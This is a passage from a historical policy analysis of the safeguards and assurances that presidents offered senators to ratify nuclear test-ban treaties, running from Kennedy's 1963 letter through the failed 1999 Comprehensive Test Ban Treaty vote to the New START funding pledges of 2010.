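The annex is fairly precise about monitoring. Gilpatric wrote in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)* that the existing network had a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting and identifying a 5-kiloton test in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China. In the most poorly covered parts of the world, a test had to reach 200 to 500 kilotons for the network to have the same chance. Underground, the network could detect tests of about 1 kiloton in granite but only 10 to 20 kilotons in dry, loose ground, and it often couldn't tell an explosion from an earthquake. The government planned to improve underground detection by about a factor of two, but it had not yet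 decided whether to build a satellite system.

He also explained that a network with a three-in-four chance of identifying a test leaves a cheat a one-in-four chance of escaping. A government that wants a three-in-four chance of escaping has to test at a much lower yield. He added that whether a given risk would deter Moscow was a separate judgement, which depended on what Moscow stood to gain.

Gilpatric told Russell how many tests were planned, a number that censors have removed from the published copy, but wrote that quality mattered more than quantity and that the estimate might rise or fall. The White House wanted similar flexibility in interpreting the treaty. At a staff meeting two days earlier, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had said that the success of treaties depended on their "artful interpretation". He argued for keeping the definition of an underground test "indefinite",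 because nobody knew what the country would need to test in ten years.

Jackson eventually backed the treaty. FAS describes the support of Jackson and Stuart Symington, another respected military specialist, as significant but far from enthusiastic. Under Kreps and colleagues' model, Jackson was the natural endorser.

### The president's letter

Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader, got the promises into a presidential letter. He had about 40,000 letters in his office, and petitions against the treaty with another 10,000 names. In his speech of 11 September, printed in the Congressional Record, he told the Senate that he had first drafted a resolution for both houses to calm public fears, but then decided that assurances should come from the commander in chief. He called the officials who had testified so far the "second echelon".

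On Monday 9 September, Dirksen and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, spent 45 minutes with Kennedy. Dirksen insisted that the president state America's right to resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union violated the treaty, and Kennedy put the word in his letter. Dirksen received the letter by hand at 6:30 the next evening and read it to the Senate the day after.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four of them took up the Chiefs' safeguards:

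| Safeguard | Fear behind it | Kennedy's assurance |
|---|---|---|
| A. Underground tests | Soviet weapons would pull ahead | No. 1: tests carried forward "vigorously and diligently", with the necessary funds |
| B. Laboratories | Scientists would leave | No. 7: strong laboratories and a vigorous weapons programme |
| C. Readiness to resume | Moscow would restart without warning | No. 2: a "posture of readiness" and the right to resume "forthwith" |
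| D. Monitoring | Moscow would test in secret | No. 3: better detection "as required" |

Kennedy's wording is close to the Chiefs', but some of the differences matter. Under assurance 1, underground testing would continue only until changes in other countries' policies made a more comprehensive treaty possible, a condition the Chiefs had not included. Their safeguard C called for the means to test promptly. Kennedy promised readiness but did not say how soon tests could start, and "forthwith" applied only to the right to resume them. Assurance 7 went beyond the Chiefs' list by also promising enough long-range forces to destroy any aggressor after a surprise attack.

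The other four assurances dealt with other fears. Former President Eisenhower had asked for a "reservation" to protect the use of nuclear weapons in war. Dirksen worried that a formal reservation would need the other parties' agreement, when 89 countries had already signed. He contacted Eisenhower through an assistant and concluded that Eisenhower really wanted a firm assurance that the weapons would be available. Kennedy gave that assurance in assurance 4. In debate reprinted in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, cited the letter when he told a colleague that this was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty".

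Assurances 5 and 6 did not concern testing. Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, was demanding that the Soviet Union withdraw its troops from Cuba as a condition of the treaty. Kennedy promised only that he would act if anyone used Cuba to circumvent the treaty. TIME's *The Congress* reported that Goldwater admitted he would vote no even if the troops left, so Kennedy could hardly have won him over. But the promise gave other senators who worried about Cuba something to tell their voters.

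Any country could sign the treaty, including East Germany, whose government Washington did not recognize. Critics could say that accepting its signature amounted to recognition. Kennedy quoted his secretary of state as saying that signing did not change East Germany's status.

In Assurance 8, Kennedy promised to keep developing peaceful nuclear explosions underground and to seek international permission for atmospheric ones if they ever became useful.

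Assurances 4 and 6 required nothing new of the administration, because they only restated how it already read the treaty. The Cuban promise would require action only if the danger arose. Such promises are easy to add to a package and give senators an answer for worried constituents, but they don't make the country any safer.

Carl Curtis, a Nebraska Republican, made a similar complaint about the whole exercise when he questioned Dirksen after the speech. He asked whether it is better to calm a man who fears his house is on fire or to find out if it is burning. He also pointed out that Eisenhower had promised readiness during the earlier moratorium, but the country had let its Pacific base at Johnston Island run down. Dirksen replied that one failure did not prove readiness couldn't be maintained, as long as Congress and the president cooperated.

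### Whether the package moved votes

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The treaty needed 66 votes, so 15 supporters would have had to switch to defeat it.

The treaty would probably have passed without the letter. More than three weeks earlier, Democrat and Chronicle's *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963) described it as heading for overwhelming ratification. Dirksen announced his support on the day he visited the White House, before Kennedy had sent the letter, and he and Mansfield were already predicting a two-thirds majority, according to The Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963). The same day, the Senate's Preparedness Subcommittee issued a report, approved 6–1, that warned of serious military disadvantages. Its chairman, John Stennis, came out against the treaty, as did Russell, but FAS thought they had done so too late to sway many votes. On 12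 September Kennedy was asking for the "widest possible margin", according to Realtime1960s' *Following are highlights of President Kennedy's news conference today*, which suggests that he did not fear defeat.

Dirksen also had his own reasons for supporting the treaty. The Republican platform of 1960 had called for an early agreement to end atmospheric tests, and he took platforms seriously. He thought rejection would hand Moscow a propaganda victory, and he spoke at length about Hiroshima. Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013), a newspaper column, also mentions Dirksen's request that the government drop an investigation of Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's former chief of staff. A column written 50 years later is weak evidence of a private bargain, but it raises the possibility that the public package was not the whole deal.

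The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, calls Kennedy's assurances instrumental in winning Dirksen and, through him, the Senate. After Dirksen's speech, TIME wrote that he had assured ratification. That is plausible, because about three quarters of the Republicans who voted, or roughly 25 senators, supported the treaty. It would have failed if Dirksen had opposed it and taken 15 of them with him. He declared his support before he had the letter, but Kennedy had already agreed to write it.

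The safeguards probably mattered a great deal to the treaty's passage, mainly because they secured the Chiefs' support. The newspaper's optimistic forecast of 18 August gave the Chiefs' unanimous backing as a reason for its optimism. That backing depended on the safeguards, so the forecast shows only that the treaty could probably have passed without Kennedy's letter. If the Chiefs had testified against the treaty, Russell and Stennis would have had their strongest witnesses in August, when many senators were still undecided. The letter most likely widened the margin and gave Dirksen a reply to the people writing to him.

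### What the promises cost

On 31 October, five weeks after the vote, a panel of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took up the first request for money to carry out the promises. *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) covers the request, which was for $17.945 million for 12 buildings at the weapons laboratories and the Nevada test site. This raised that year's construction authorization by about 10 percent. Most of the money was for scientific work, including $5.9 million for a radiochemistry building at the Livermore laboratory in California, but the promise of "modern laboratories" was broad enough to include $255,000 for a bigger cafeteria there.

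The Defence Department's share was much larger, according to the Office of the Historian's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965*:

| Safeguard | Fiscal 1964, $ million | Proposed for fiscal 1965, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| A. Underground tests | 9.5 | 22.6 |
| B. Laboratories | 45.9 | 49.8 |
| C. Readiness to resume | 88.0 | 77.4 |
| D. Monitoring | 101.1 | 127.6 |
| Total | 244.5 | 277.4 |

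These figures leave out the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the warheads and ran the laboratories, so they understate the first two rows most. In 1964, more than a third of the department's safeguard money went to readiness, which meant preparing for tests that the treaty forbade and that might never happen.

### Underground tests and laboratories

The United States kept the promise to test underground, at least for the first seven years. By the usual count, which draws on the Energy Department's official list and excludes joint tests with Britain, it conducted 10 underground tests in 1961, 57 in 1962 and 43 in 1963. From 1964 to 1970 it averaged about 45 a year, with a peak of 56 in 1968. So the safeguard maintained a high rate of testing that the country had reached before the treaty.

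The underground tests proved more useful than many had expected in 1963. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, credited the programme with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective against defended targets. Designers no longer had much need to test in the atmosphere. This made it easier to justify safeguard A, which promised underground testing, and harder to justify safeguard C, which promised readiness to resume atmospheric tests.

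Testing then fell by about half, to an average of 23 tests a year from 1971 to 1976. It is impossible to tell from the text whether this broke the promise. Twenty-three tests a year are certainly "continuing", and a president could call them "comprehensive" if they covered enough kinds of weapon, but "aggressive" has no number attached to it. When the Senate approved a later treaty in 1990, the safeguard called only for "effective and continuing" tests, and the United States held its last test two years later.

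The laboratories survived, and the Chiefs went on asking for more money for them.

### Readiness to resume atmospheric tests

Safeguard C had the most eventful history. In September 1964, the Defence Department and the Atomic Energy Commission announced a dry run near Johnston Island the next month, using aircraft and unloaded weapons, according to The Press' *Nuclear Tests* (1964). They aimed to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet breach. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) records that by 1965 they could begin with bombs dropped from aircraft and some missile launches two months after an order.

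To keep this up, Sandia took part in full-scale exercises in the Pacific every year from 1964 to 1968. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people. Three converted Air Force jets served as flying laboratories. Between exercises, their crews flew scientific expeditions to study solar eclipses and the northern lights, partly to stay in practice.

In October 1969, the two agencies cut the programme back for technical and budgetary reasons. They ended the joint exercises, cut contractor support by about half and arranged to hand Johnston Atoll over to the Air Force. Planners now expected to need five to six months for the first tests of new devices, and 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests of the Spartan missile-defence warhead. By September 1970, the commission had disposed of most of its support equipment in the Pacific and would have had to buy or borrow replacements before testing again.

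Sandia dates the end of the programme to 1975. In January 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service, President Ford redefined the safeguard as maintaining a "basic capability" to resume, dropping the word "promptly". In 1993 Congress barred any spending on the capability. The safeguard had formally been in place for 30 years, but two-month readiness was maintained for only about four of them.

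Curtis's prediction came true, but the consequences he feared did not follow. The Soviet Union never gave the United States a reason to resume atmospheric tests. George Kistiakowsky, a former White House science adviser, had told the Senate in 1963 that resuming tests quickly was less important than people thought, because a typical weapon system takes three to eight years to develop. The treaty also required three months' notice of withdrawal, so the ability to resume within two months was an advantage only if the United States responded to a violation by testing at once.

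The programme was easy to cut because nobody needed it in an ordinary year. Underground tests gave designers data for new warheads, and intelligence agencies used the monitoring network every day. By contrast, the Pacific aircraft and exercises were mainly insurance, and they had few defenders once the fear of 1961 had faded.

### The Chiefs grade the promises

The Chiefs kept checking how well the government was supporting each safeguard and reported regularly to the defence secretary. Their fifteenth report, sent in July 1977, covered July 1975 to September 1976. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), they rated support for readiness "adequate" and support for underground testing and the laboratories "marginally adequate". A censor has removed the next passage, which probably rated support for monitoring.

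The readiness programme therefore got the best mark, although it was the promise the government had done most to abandon. By Sandia's account the programme no longer existed for much of the period, but Ford had changed the standard halfway through to a "basic capability", which is not hard to maintain. Underground testing got a lower mark even though the country was still carrying out about 20 tests a year.

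The Chiefs also had a stake in the grades they gave. In the same report, they recommended more money for the laboratories and argued that the new test ban Carter was then exploring would make laboratories and monitoring even more important. The reports kept the safeguards on the Pentagon's agenda for at least 14 years. But they had little force, because the Chiefs had supported the treaty in 1963 in exchange for the safeguards and could not withdraw that support when the funding fell.

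### Why the wording was loose

General wording made the safeguards easy to accept. Senators who wanted an arms build-up could interpret "vigorous" differently from those who wanted disarmament. The administration did not have to commit future budgets or reveal secret test plans to Moscow. A firm deadline would also have been awkward, because in September 1963 nobody knew how quickly the United States could prepare a Pacific test.

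The vagueness of "prompt" became a problem later, because officials could use the word for a country that needed two months to test, or even six. The 1969 cuts therefore required neither a change to the safeguard nor a Senate vote. If Kennedy had promised to be able to test within three months, the same cuts would have openly broken his promise, and someone would have had to explain them to Russell or Jackson.

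Specific numbers in a promise have drawbacks too. A three-month deadline in the 1963 package might have kept an expensive fleet flying into the 1970s for tests that designers by then hardly needed. The drafters came close to a workable compromise in August 1963, when they backed general promises with Taylor's criteria and Gilpatric's figures, which officials could revise as technology changed. But Gilpatric's figures were secret, so most senators and the public could not use them to check whether the government was keeping its promises.

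## Checking that the treaty leaves room for the promise: the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

Kennedy could promise vigorous underground testing in 1963 because the Limited Test Ban Treaty left such tests legal. Bill Clinton wanted to ban underground tests too, so he had to offer the Senate's hawks something else. On 11 August 1995 he announced that the United States would seek a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban every nuclear explosion, however small, and he set six safeguards as conditions for joining it. In October 1999 the Senate adopted the safeguards without objection and rejected the treaty the next day.

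### The six safeguards

Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, described the safeguards as "concrete" and "specific". The full list appears in the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigned for the treaty. In plain words:

| Safeguard | What Clinton promised | Change from 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A science-based programme, with many kinds of experiment, to keep warheads safe and reliable | Replaces underground testing |
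| B | Modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | Almost none |
| C | A "basic capability" to resume banned tests if the treaty no longer binds the United States | Extends to underground tests, but drops "promptly" |
| D | Continued research into better ways of monitoring the treaty | Promises research rather than better monitoring itself |
| E | Broad intelligence on nuclear weapons programmes worldwide | Part of D until 1990 |
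| F | Readiness to withdraw and test if confidence in a critical warhead fails | New |

Clinton admitted in the same statement that American monitoring could not detect very small tests with high confidence. Safeguard D addressed this weakness, but he could offer only research.

### Safeguard F, step by step

Safeguard F was the only one that offered hawks any nuclear tests, and the United States would have had to leave the treaty to conduct them. Treaties of this kind let a party withdraw when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Clinton declared in advance that a safe and reliable stockpile was such an interest. In the version the Senate adopted in 1999, the procedure ran as follows:

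1. The three laboratory directors, the commander of Strategic Command (which runs the long-range nuclear forces) and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of defence and energy officials, advise the secretaries of defence and energy.
2. By 31 December each year, the two secretaries certify to the president whether the stockpile is safe and reliable "to a high degree of confidence". The president sends the certification to Congress within 30 days.
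3. If they cannot certify it, they say whether they think testing is necessary. They put their reasons in writing, along with the advisers' views and any dissent.
4. If the president decides that testing is necessary, he consults the Senate, withdraws from the treaty and tests.

Clinton had said only that he "would be prepared" to withdraw. Under the Senate's text, the president "shall" withdraw, but only if he decides that tests are necessary.

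Robert Smith, a New Hampshire senator who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces, didn't believe that any president would use this exit. In the debate of 12 October, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), he argued that treaties become hard to leave, citing the United States' continued observance of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. George W. Bush withdrew from that treaty in 2002, so Smith was too pessimistic about what a determined president would do. Smith also asked whether withdrawal would come too late for the country to catch up, which is harder to answer. In 2009 a congressional commission was still asking for enough money to keep the country ready to test within 24 months.

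Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, argued against safeguard C by citing Kennedy's 1962 statement that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never take place. The decline of the Pacific test programme after 1963 gives that argument some support.

### How stockpile stewardship was meant to replace tests

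Stockpile stewardship is the American programme for keeping nuclear warheads reliable without explosive tests. A warhead has thousands of parts, and some of its materials decay. American designers expected a warhead to last about 20 years before a new design replaced it. With no new designs coming, the laboratories had to know how the existing warheads were ageing.

The laboratories inspect a sample of weapons every year, taking them apart to look for deterioration, and replace parts that have a limited life. They also run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and feed the results, with data from about 1,000 past tests, into computer simulations. Congress paid for the world's largest laser, a machine that takes detailed x-rays of imploding mock cores, and a series of supercomputers. In 1999 the fastest supercomputer could perform more than 3 trillion operations a second, and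 the laboratories were aiming for 100 trillion within five years.

In a letter that Joe Biden read to the Senate, Sig Hecker, the director of Los Alamos until 1997, wrote that the laboratories had found several problems since 1992 that they would once have investigated with a nuclear test. He said they had instead used calculations, non-nuclear experiments and old test data, and were confident enough in the solutions to certify the weapons.

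The Congressional Research Service counts $68.9 billion in appropriations for stewardship from fiscal year 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation. On average, Congress gave 1.9 percent more than presidents requested.

Opponents doubted that any such programme could find every fault. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who led the campaign against the treaty, cited a 1987 Livermore laboratory report that a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem. Supporters answered with a 1996 study by the three laboratories, described in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. Tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Only one of 387 tests since 1970 had detected a fault caused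 by ageing.

Both sets of figures can be true, because one counts designs and the other counts defects. Inspectors found nearly all the faults, but the few they missed could have affected whole classes of weapon. The supporters' figures matter more for a stockpile of old, well-tested designs. Nearly all the faults revealed by tests were in weapons fielded before 1970, which the military had since retired.

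### How the Senate took the safeguards and refused the treaty

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms refused to hold hearings until the administration sent him two unrelated sets of agreements, one of them the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked him to relent, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's business.

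Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, then surprised the Democrats by offering an early vote. They accepted on 1 October. Under the agreement, the Senate would bypass the Foreign Relations Committee, debate the treaty for 14 hours and vote as soon as 12 October. Each party's leader could propose one amendment.

Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, used his amendment to write the six safeguards into the resolution of ratification. Helms told the Senate, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards", and it adopted them by unanimous consent on 12 October. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, voted "present". All the other Democrats voted in favour, but only four Republicans joined them, which left the treaty 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

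Helms had little reason to object to the safeguards. They called for strong laboratories, good intelligence and an ability to test, all of which he favoured, and accepting them did not commit him to vote for the treaty.

### The treaty banned what hawks wanted

One explanation for the defeat is that the treaty prohibited the thing its opponents most wanted in return. Clinton could promise many kinds of nuclear work, but not the kind that would have met their main objection:

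| What sceptics wanted | Does the treaty allow it? | What the safeguards offered |
|---|---|---|
| Test explosions of existing warheads | No | Stewardship, or withdrawal under F |
| New warhead designs | Only without test explosions | Nothing |
| More safety features in old warheads | Only those that need no test explosion | Nothing specific |
| Readiness to resume testing | Yes | C |
| Better monitoring and intelligence | Yes | D and E |
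| New production plants, missiles and submarines | Yes | Nothing |

A week before the vote, Spring (1999) made this objection in detail in *Why the Administration's Stockpile Stewardship Will Harm the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He argued that the safeguards covered the safety and reliability of existing warheads, but not whether those warheads could still destroy their assigned targets. If an adversary hardened its missile silos or put its missiles on trucks, the United States might need a new warhead, which it would have to test. He added that Clinton could not have included military effectiveness in the safeguards without admitting that the United States would eventually have to leave the treaty.

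Supporters valued the ban largely because it would limit new designs in Russia and China as well as in the United States. Helms replied that the United States modernized its weapons mainly to carry out new missions and overcome improved enemy defences, so limits on other countries' warheads would not remove the need to modernize. No wording of safeguard A could have settled this disagreement, because stewardship might satisfy a senator who wanted the existing weapons to keep working, but not one who wanted new ones.

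The dispute over safety was narrower. Kyl pointed out that only one of the nine warhead types had all six available safety features, and that adding some of them would require tests. The Arms Control Association replied that the Joint Chiefs had already considered 15 more tests for such improvements. The Defense Department, the Navy and the Air Force had decided the upgrades weren't worth making, partly because crews now stored and handled the weapons more safely.

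Opponents also thought the treaty unverifiable, and domestic promises could do little about that. Kyl described how a country could muffle a test by detonating it in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A 1,000-ton explosion might then look like one of 14 tons. Thirty of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council would have to agree before inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Defence Secretary William Cohen and General Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that tests too small to detect would not be militarily significant. Safeguards D and E could improve American detection, but changing the inspection rule would have meant reopening the treaty.

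The Senate's earlier vote on test limits fits this explanation. In 1990 it unanimously approved limits on the size of underground tests, with safeguards that still promised such tests would continue. But a Republican was president then and the Cold War was ending, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban.

### No hawk endorsed it

Clinton also lacked a hawk to endorse the treaty. None of the four Republicans who voted for it, John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter, was known as one. By the evening of 8 October, Richard Lugar, John Warner, Pete Domenici and Chuck Hagel had all announced they would vote no. Warner chaired the Armed Services Committee, which gave him much the same standing Nunn had in 1979.

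Lugar's refusal was probably the most damaging. He was an Indiana Republican with long experience of arms control, and he later backed New START. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record, opponents of the treaty called his decision the "kiss-of-death" and told Republicans they could now reject the treaty without serious political consequences. This fits the model of Kreps and colleagues, because a refusal from someone who usually supports such treaties is stronger evidence of danger than one from a committed hawk.

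The administration had not seriously tried to recruit an endorser. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, blames the White House for not appointing anyone to coordinate the campaign while the administration dealt with NATO expansion, impeachment and the war over Kosovo. Each party could also offer only one amendment, which left hardly any way to write a particular senator's demands into the resolution.

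More effort might not have worked. If Warner's real objection was to a permanent ban on tests, Clinton had little to offer him. The treaty may therefore have lacked an endorser partly because of what it prohibited.

### Former secretaries and uneasy directors

The Joint Chiefs and several of their former chairmen supported the treaty with Clinton's safeguards, and 32 Nobel laureates in physics urged the Senate to ratify it. But six former defence secretaries wrote to Lott that confidence in the stockpile "would inevitably decline" without tests, and their letter gave undecided Republicans a respectable reason to vote no. The six were James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney, Frank Carlucci, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird, who had made his support for SALT I conditional on weapons programmes.

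The laboratory directors were expected to support the treaty. In 1995 Clinton had cited their assurance that stewardship could meet the challenge. They were more guarded before the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. Bruce Tarter of Livermore called stewardship "an excellent bet" but "not a sure thing". Paul Robinson of Sandia said he couldn't guarantee that it would succeed, or even that anyone could prove it had. When Warner asked when the full set of tools would be ready, John Browne of Los Alamos said between 2005 and 2010, Tarter agreed, and Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years.

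Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, then asked the three directors whether they would accept stewardship as a substitute for testing. The exchange appears in the Congressional Record (1999) for 8 October. Tarter said yes, provided they could rely on safeguard F. Browne agreed but also wanted sustained resources, and Robinson agreed too. The next day all three said in a statement that they were confident a fully supported programme could maintain the deterrent. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said that the directors worked for the president and had agreed only after a good deal of pressing.

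Biden thought they were mainly worried about whether the money and safeguard F would materialize. He also pointed out that stewardship was already working, and that the laboratories would need the most powerful computers only as the warheads aged. This fairly answers Warner's suggestion that the country would go years without an adequate substitute for testing.

The administration had rested its case for the treaty so heavily on stewardship that any scientist's caution about the programme, including the directors', became an argument against the treaty. No honest scientist could promise that an unfinished programme would work forever. Cohen told Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, that he would not support the treaty without the programme, and that if there was doubt about it, the country should go back to testing. Smith read this answer to the Senate twice.

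The Arms Control Association suggests that the laboratories stressed how hard the work was partly to get larger budgets. If so, a safeguard meant to win their support also rewarded them for emphasizing the difficulty.

### Party and timetable

The vote split almost entirely by party, eight months after the Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial. The schedule was also unusually short. The Foreign Relations Committee held one day of hearings on the test ban. The White House pointed out that the committee had held 23 days on the INF Treaty and 19 on START I, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. In explaining his opposition, Lugar complained that the Senate had compressed many months of work into a few days and that many senators knew little about the treaty.

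But Kyl later said that by 14 September, more than two weeks before the parties settled the schedule, 34 senators had agreed to vote no. If he was right, the treaty already lacked the votes to pass, and the short debate mainly removed the chance to change anyone's mind. Any Democrat could have blocked the schedule by objecting. The Democrats accepted it partly because they thought inaction until 2001 would be nearly as bad as defeat. Biden said that if the treaty was going to die, the world should know who had killed it.

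Many Republicans wanted to avoid the vote too. On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter saying they would rather postpone it. Lott had offered to delay the vote if Clinton promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, and Clinton refused. Daschle and Lott then tentatively agreed on a pledge with an exception for "extraordinary circumstances", but a small group of conservatives who wanted the treaty defeated outright blocked the deal.

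Party loyalty doesn't explain every no vote. John McCain, an Arizona Republican, pointed out that he had voted for START and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He said he could not support this treaty "right now" but might support one later, once scientists had proved an alternative to testing and negotiators had found a credible means of verification. A longer process might have won over a few senators like him, but the treaty needed 19 more votes, and the ban on testing gave hawks a better reason to oppose it than they had for most other treaties. It was likely to fail anyway, and partisanship and the schedule probably widened the margin.

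### Concessions the opponents could keep

Senators who voted against the treaty in 1999 lost very little of what Clinton had offered. The formal safeguards lapsed when the resolution of ratification failed, but Congress kept funding stockpile stewardship, the laboratories stayed open, and research on monitoring continued. The United States also kept its legal right to test.

Clinton had little leverage because most of his promises described work already under way. Congress had established stewardship by law in 1993, two years before he made it a safeguard. He couldn't credibly threaten to cut it if the treaty failed, because he had called a reliable stockpile a supreme national interest. The threat would also have alarmed the laboratory directors, whose support he needed. The clearest example is Domenici, who voted no even though stewardship greatly benefited his state, New Mexico, home to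 Los Alamos and most of Sandia.

A president can avoid some of this by asking a particular senator, before making the offer, whether it would change their vote. Helms would have said no. An offer also gives the president more leverage if it depends on ratification and promises something the senator wouldn't otherwise get. Clinton's package mostly failed on both counts, although it did secure the support of the Joint Chiefs.

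### Attempts to repair the package

After the defeat, Clinton asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to find out what might win over senators. His January 2001 report recommended steps that would not require renegotiating the treaty, including more money and higher priority for monitoring, multiyear stewardship budgets, and outside scientific advice. It also called for strict control over changes to warhead designs, so that small modifications would not add up to a weapon nobody could certify without a test.

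His main new idea addressed the treaty's unlimited duration. The administration and the Senate would jointly review whether the treaty still served American security ten years after ratification, and every ten years after that. If grave doubts remained, the president would be prepared to withdraw. Senators would have had a regular chance to reconsider the treaty, but it would still have lasted indefinitely unless a president chose to leave.

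Spring (2001), in *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, argued that the review would not ease political pressure for nuclear disarmament, especially pressure from within the Senate and the administration. He thought the Senate had rightly judged the original safeguards inadequate, because the United States had rarely withdrawn from arms control treaties. He predicted that the military would quietly avoid finding any need for new warheads, because that would put the treaty at risk. Shalikashvili's report also offered no route to new designs. Kyl said it recycled "the same flawed arguments" that the Senate had rejected. The new president, George W. Bush, had announced his opposition to the treaty in 1999.

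Barack Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". That June, the Congressional Research Service suggested adding two safeguards that made better use of what the treaty allowed, one for the plants that build warheads and another for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. The 1963 list covered neither, presumably because the country was then producing weapons at full speed. By 2009 some of the plants were in poor condition, including one that still relied on a steam plant built in 1954.

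The service also collected ideas for making the promises easier to check. Laboratory directors would testify to Congress each year, alongside people who disagreed with them. Crews in Nevada would rehearse a test each year by lowering a dummy device into a shaft and sealing it. Designers would compete to produce new warheads, and the plants would build a few without deploying them. Congress could require a president who withdrew from the treaty to request specific tests at the same time, to prevent him from leaving on a pretext.

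These measures would have offered hawks more than Clinton had, but some of them would have troubled the treaty's supporters, many of whom saw the ban as a step towards disarmament. Even with every Democrat in favour, Obama would have been seven or eight votes short. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, said that only tests or a new generation of warheads could ensure the stockpile's safety. The Senate did not vote on the treaty again.

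### The treaty and American testing in 2026

The treaty was still not in force in September 2026, thirty years after Clinton signed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States and China, ratify it. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States, Russia and China still refuse to ratify it.

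The United States has kept to its voluntary halt on nuclear explosions since 1992, but the policy is less certain than it was. In late 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), a podcast on arms control, discussed the confusion that followed. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and some people thought Trump meant missiles rather than explosions. Later statements from his vice-president and defence secretary did not settle the matter. The specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge.

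In 2026 the United States alleged that China had used decoupling, the method of cheating that Kyl described in 1999, to hide a nuclear test in June 2020, according to *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026). China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of small nuclear blasts (NNSA, 2026). The United States is doing the kind of research promised in safeguard D, even though it has not ratified the treaty.

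*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported a week later that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. The test ban treaty has its own procedure for on-site inspections, but nobody can use it until the treaty enters into force.

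## Funding the promise: New START in 2010

Barack Obama had more to offer sceptical senators in 2010 than Bill Clinton had in 1999, because Article V of New START allows "modernization and replacement of strategic offensive arms", as senators noted in a 2011 congressional bill. Obama could promise to request money for this work, but he could not guarantee that later Congresses would provide it or that his successor would keep requesting it. Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, while a new missile submarine takes almost 20 years to go from initial research to service.

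### The Section 1251 report

In October 2009, before New START existed, Congress required the president to send a report with any successor to START I. The requirement was in section 1251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2010. The report had to describe the president's plans for nuclear warheads, the laboratories and plants that support them, and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, and to estimate the cost over ten years. Congress added a non-binding opinion that this work was "key to enabling further reductions" and that the treaty should not limit missile defence. The text of section 1251 appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan*.

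Obama submitted the treaty and the report on 13 May 2010. The report was classified, but a White House fact sheet gave the main figures. Over fiscal years 2011 to 2020, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would get $80 billion for its work on warheads, and "well over $100 billion" would go to delivery systems.

Obama's promise to the NNSA included a funding figure for every year, so senators could argue about whether the money was enough and later check whether he had kept his promise. Kennedy had given no public figures when he promised in 1963 to test "vigorously".

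### How much of the money was new

In *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, a memo to fellow Republicans, Kyl and Corker (2010) estimated that about $70 billion of the $80 billion would only keep the existing complex running. Most of the money was therefore not a concession. The two senators had an interest in making the offer look small, but arms control supporters used much the same baseline.

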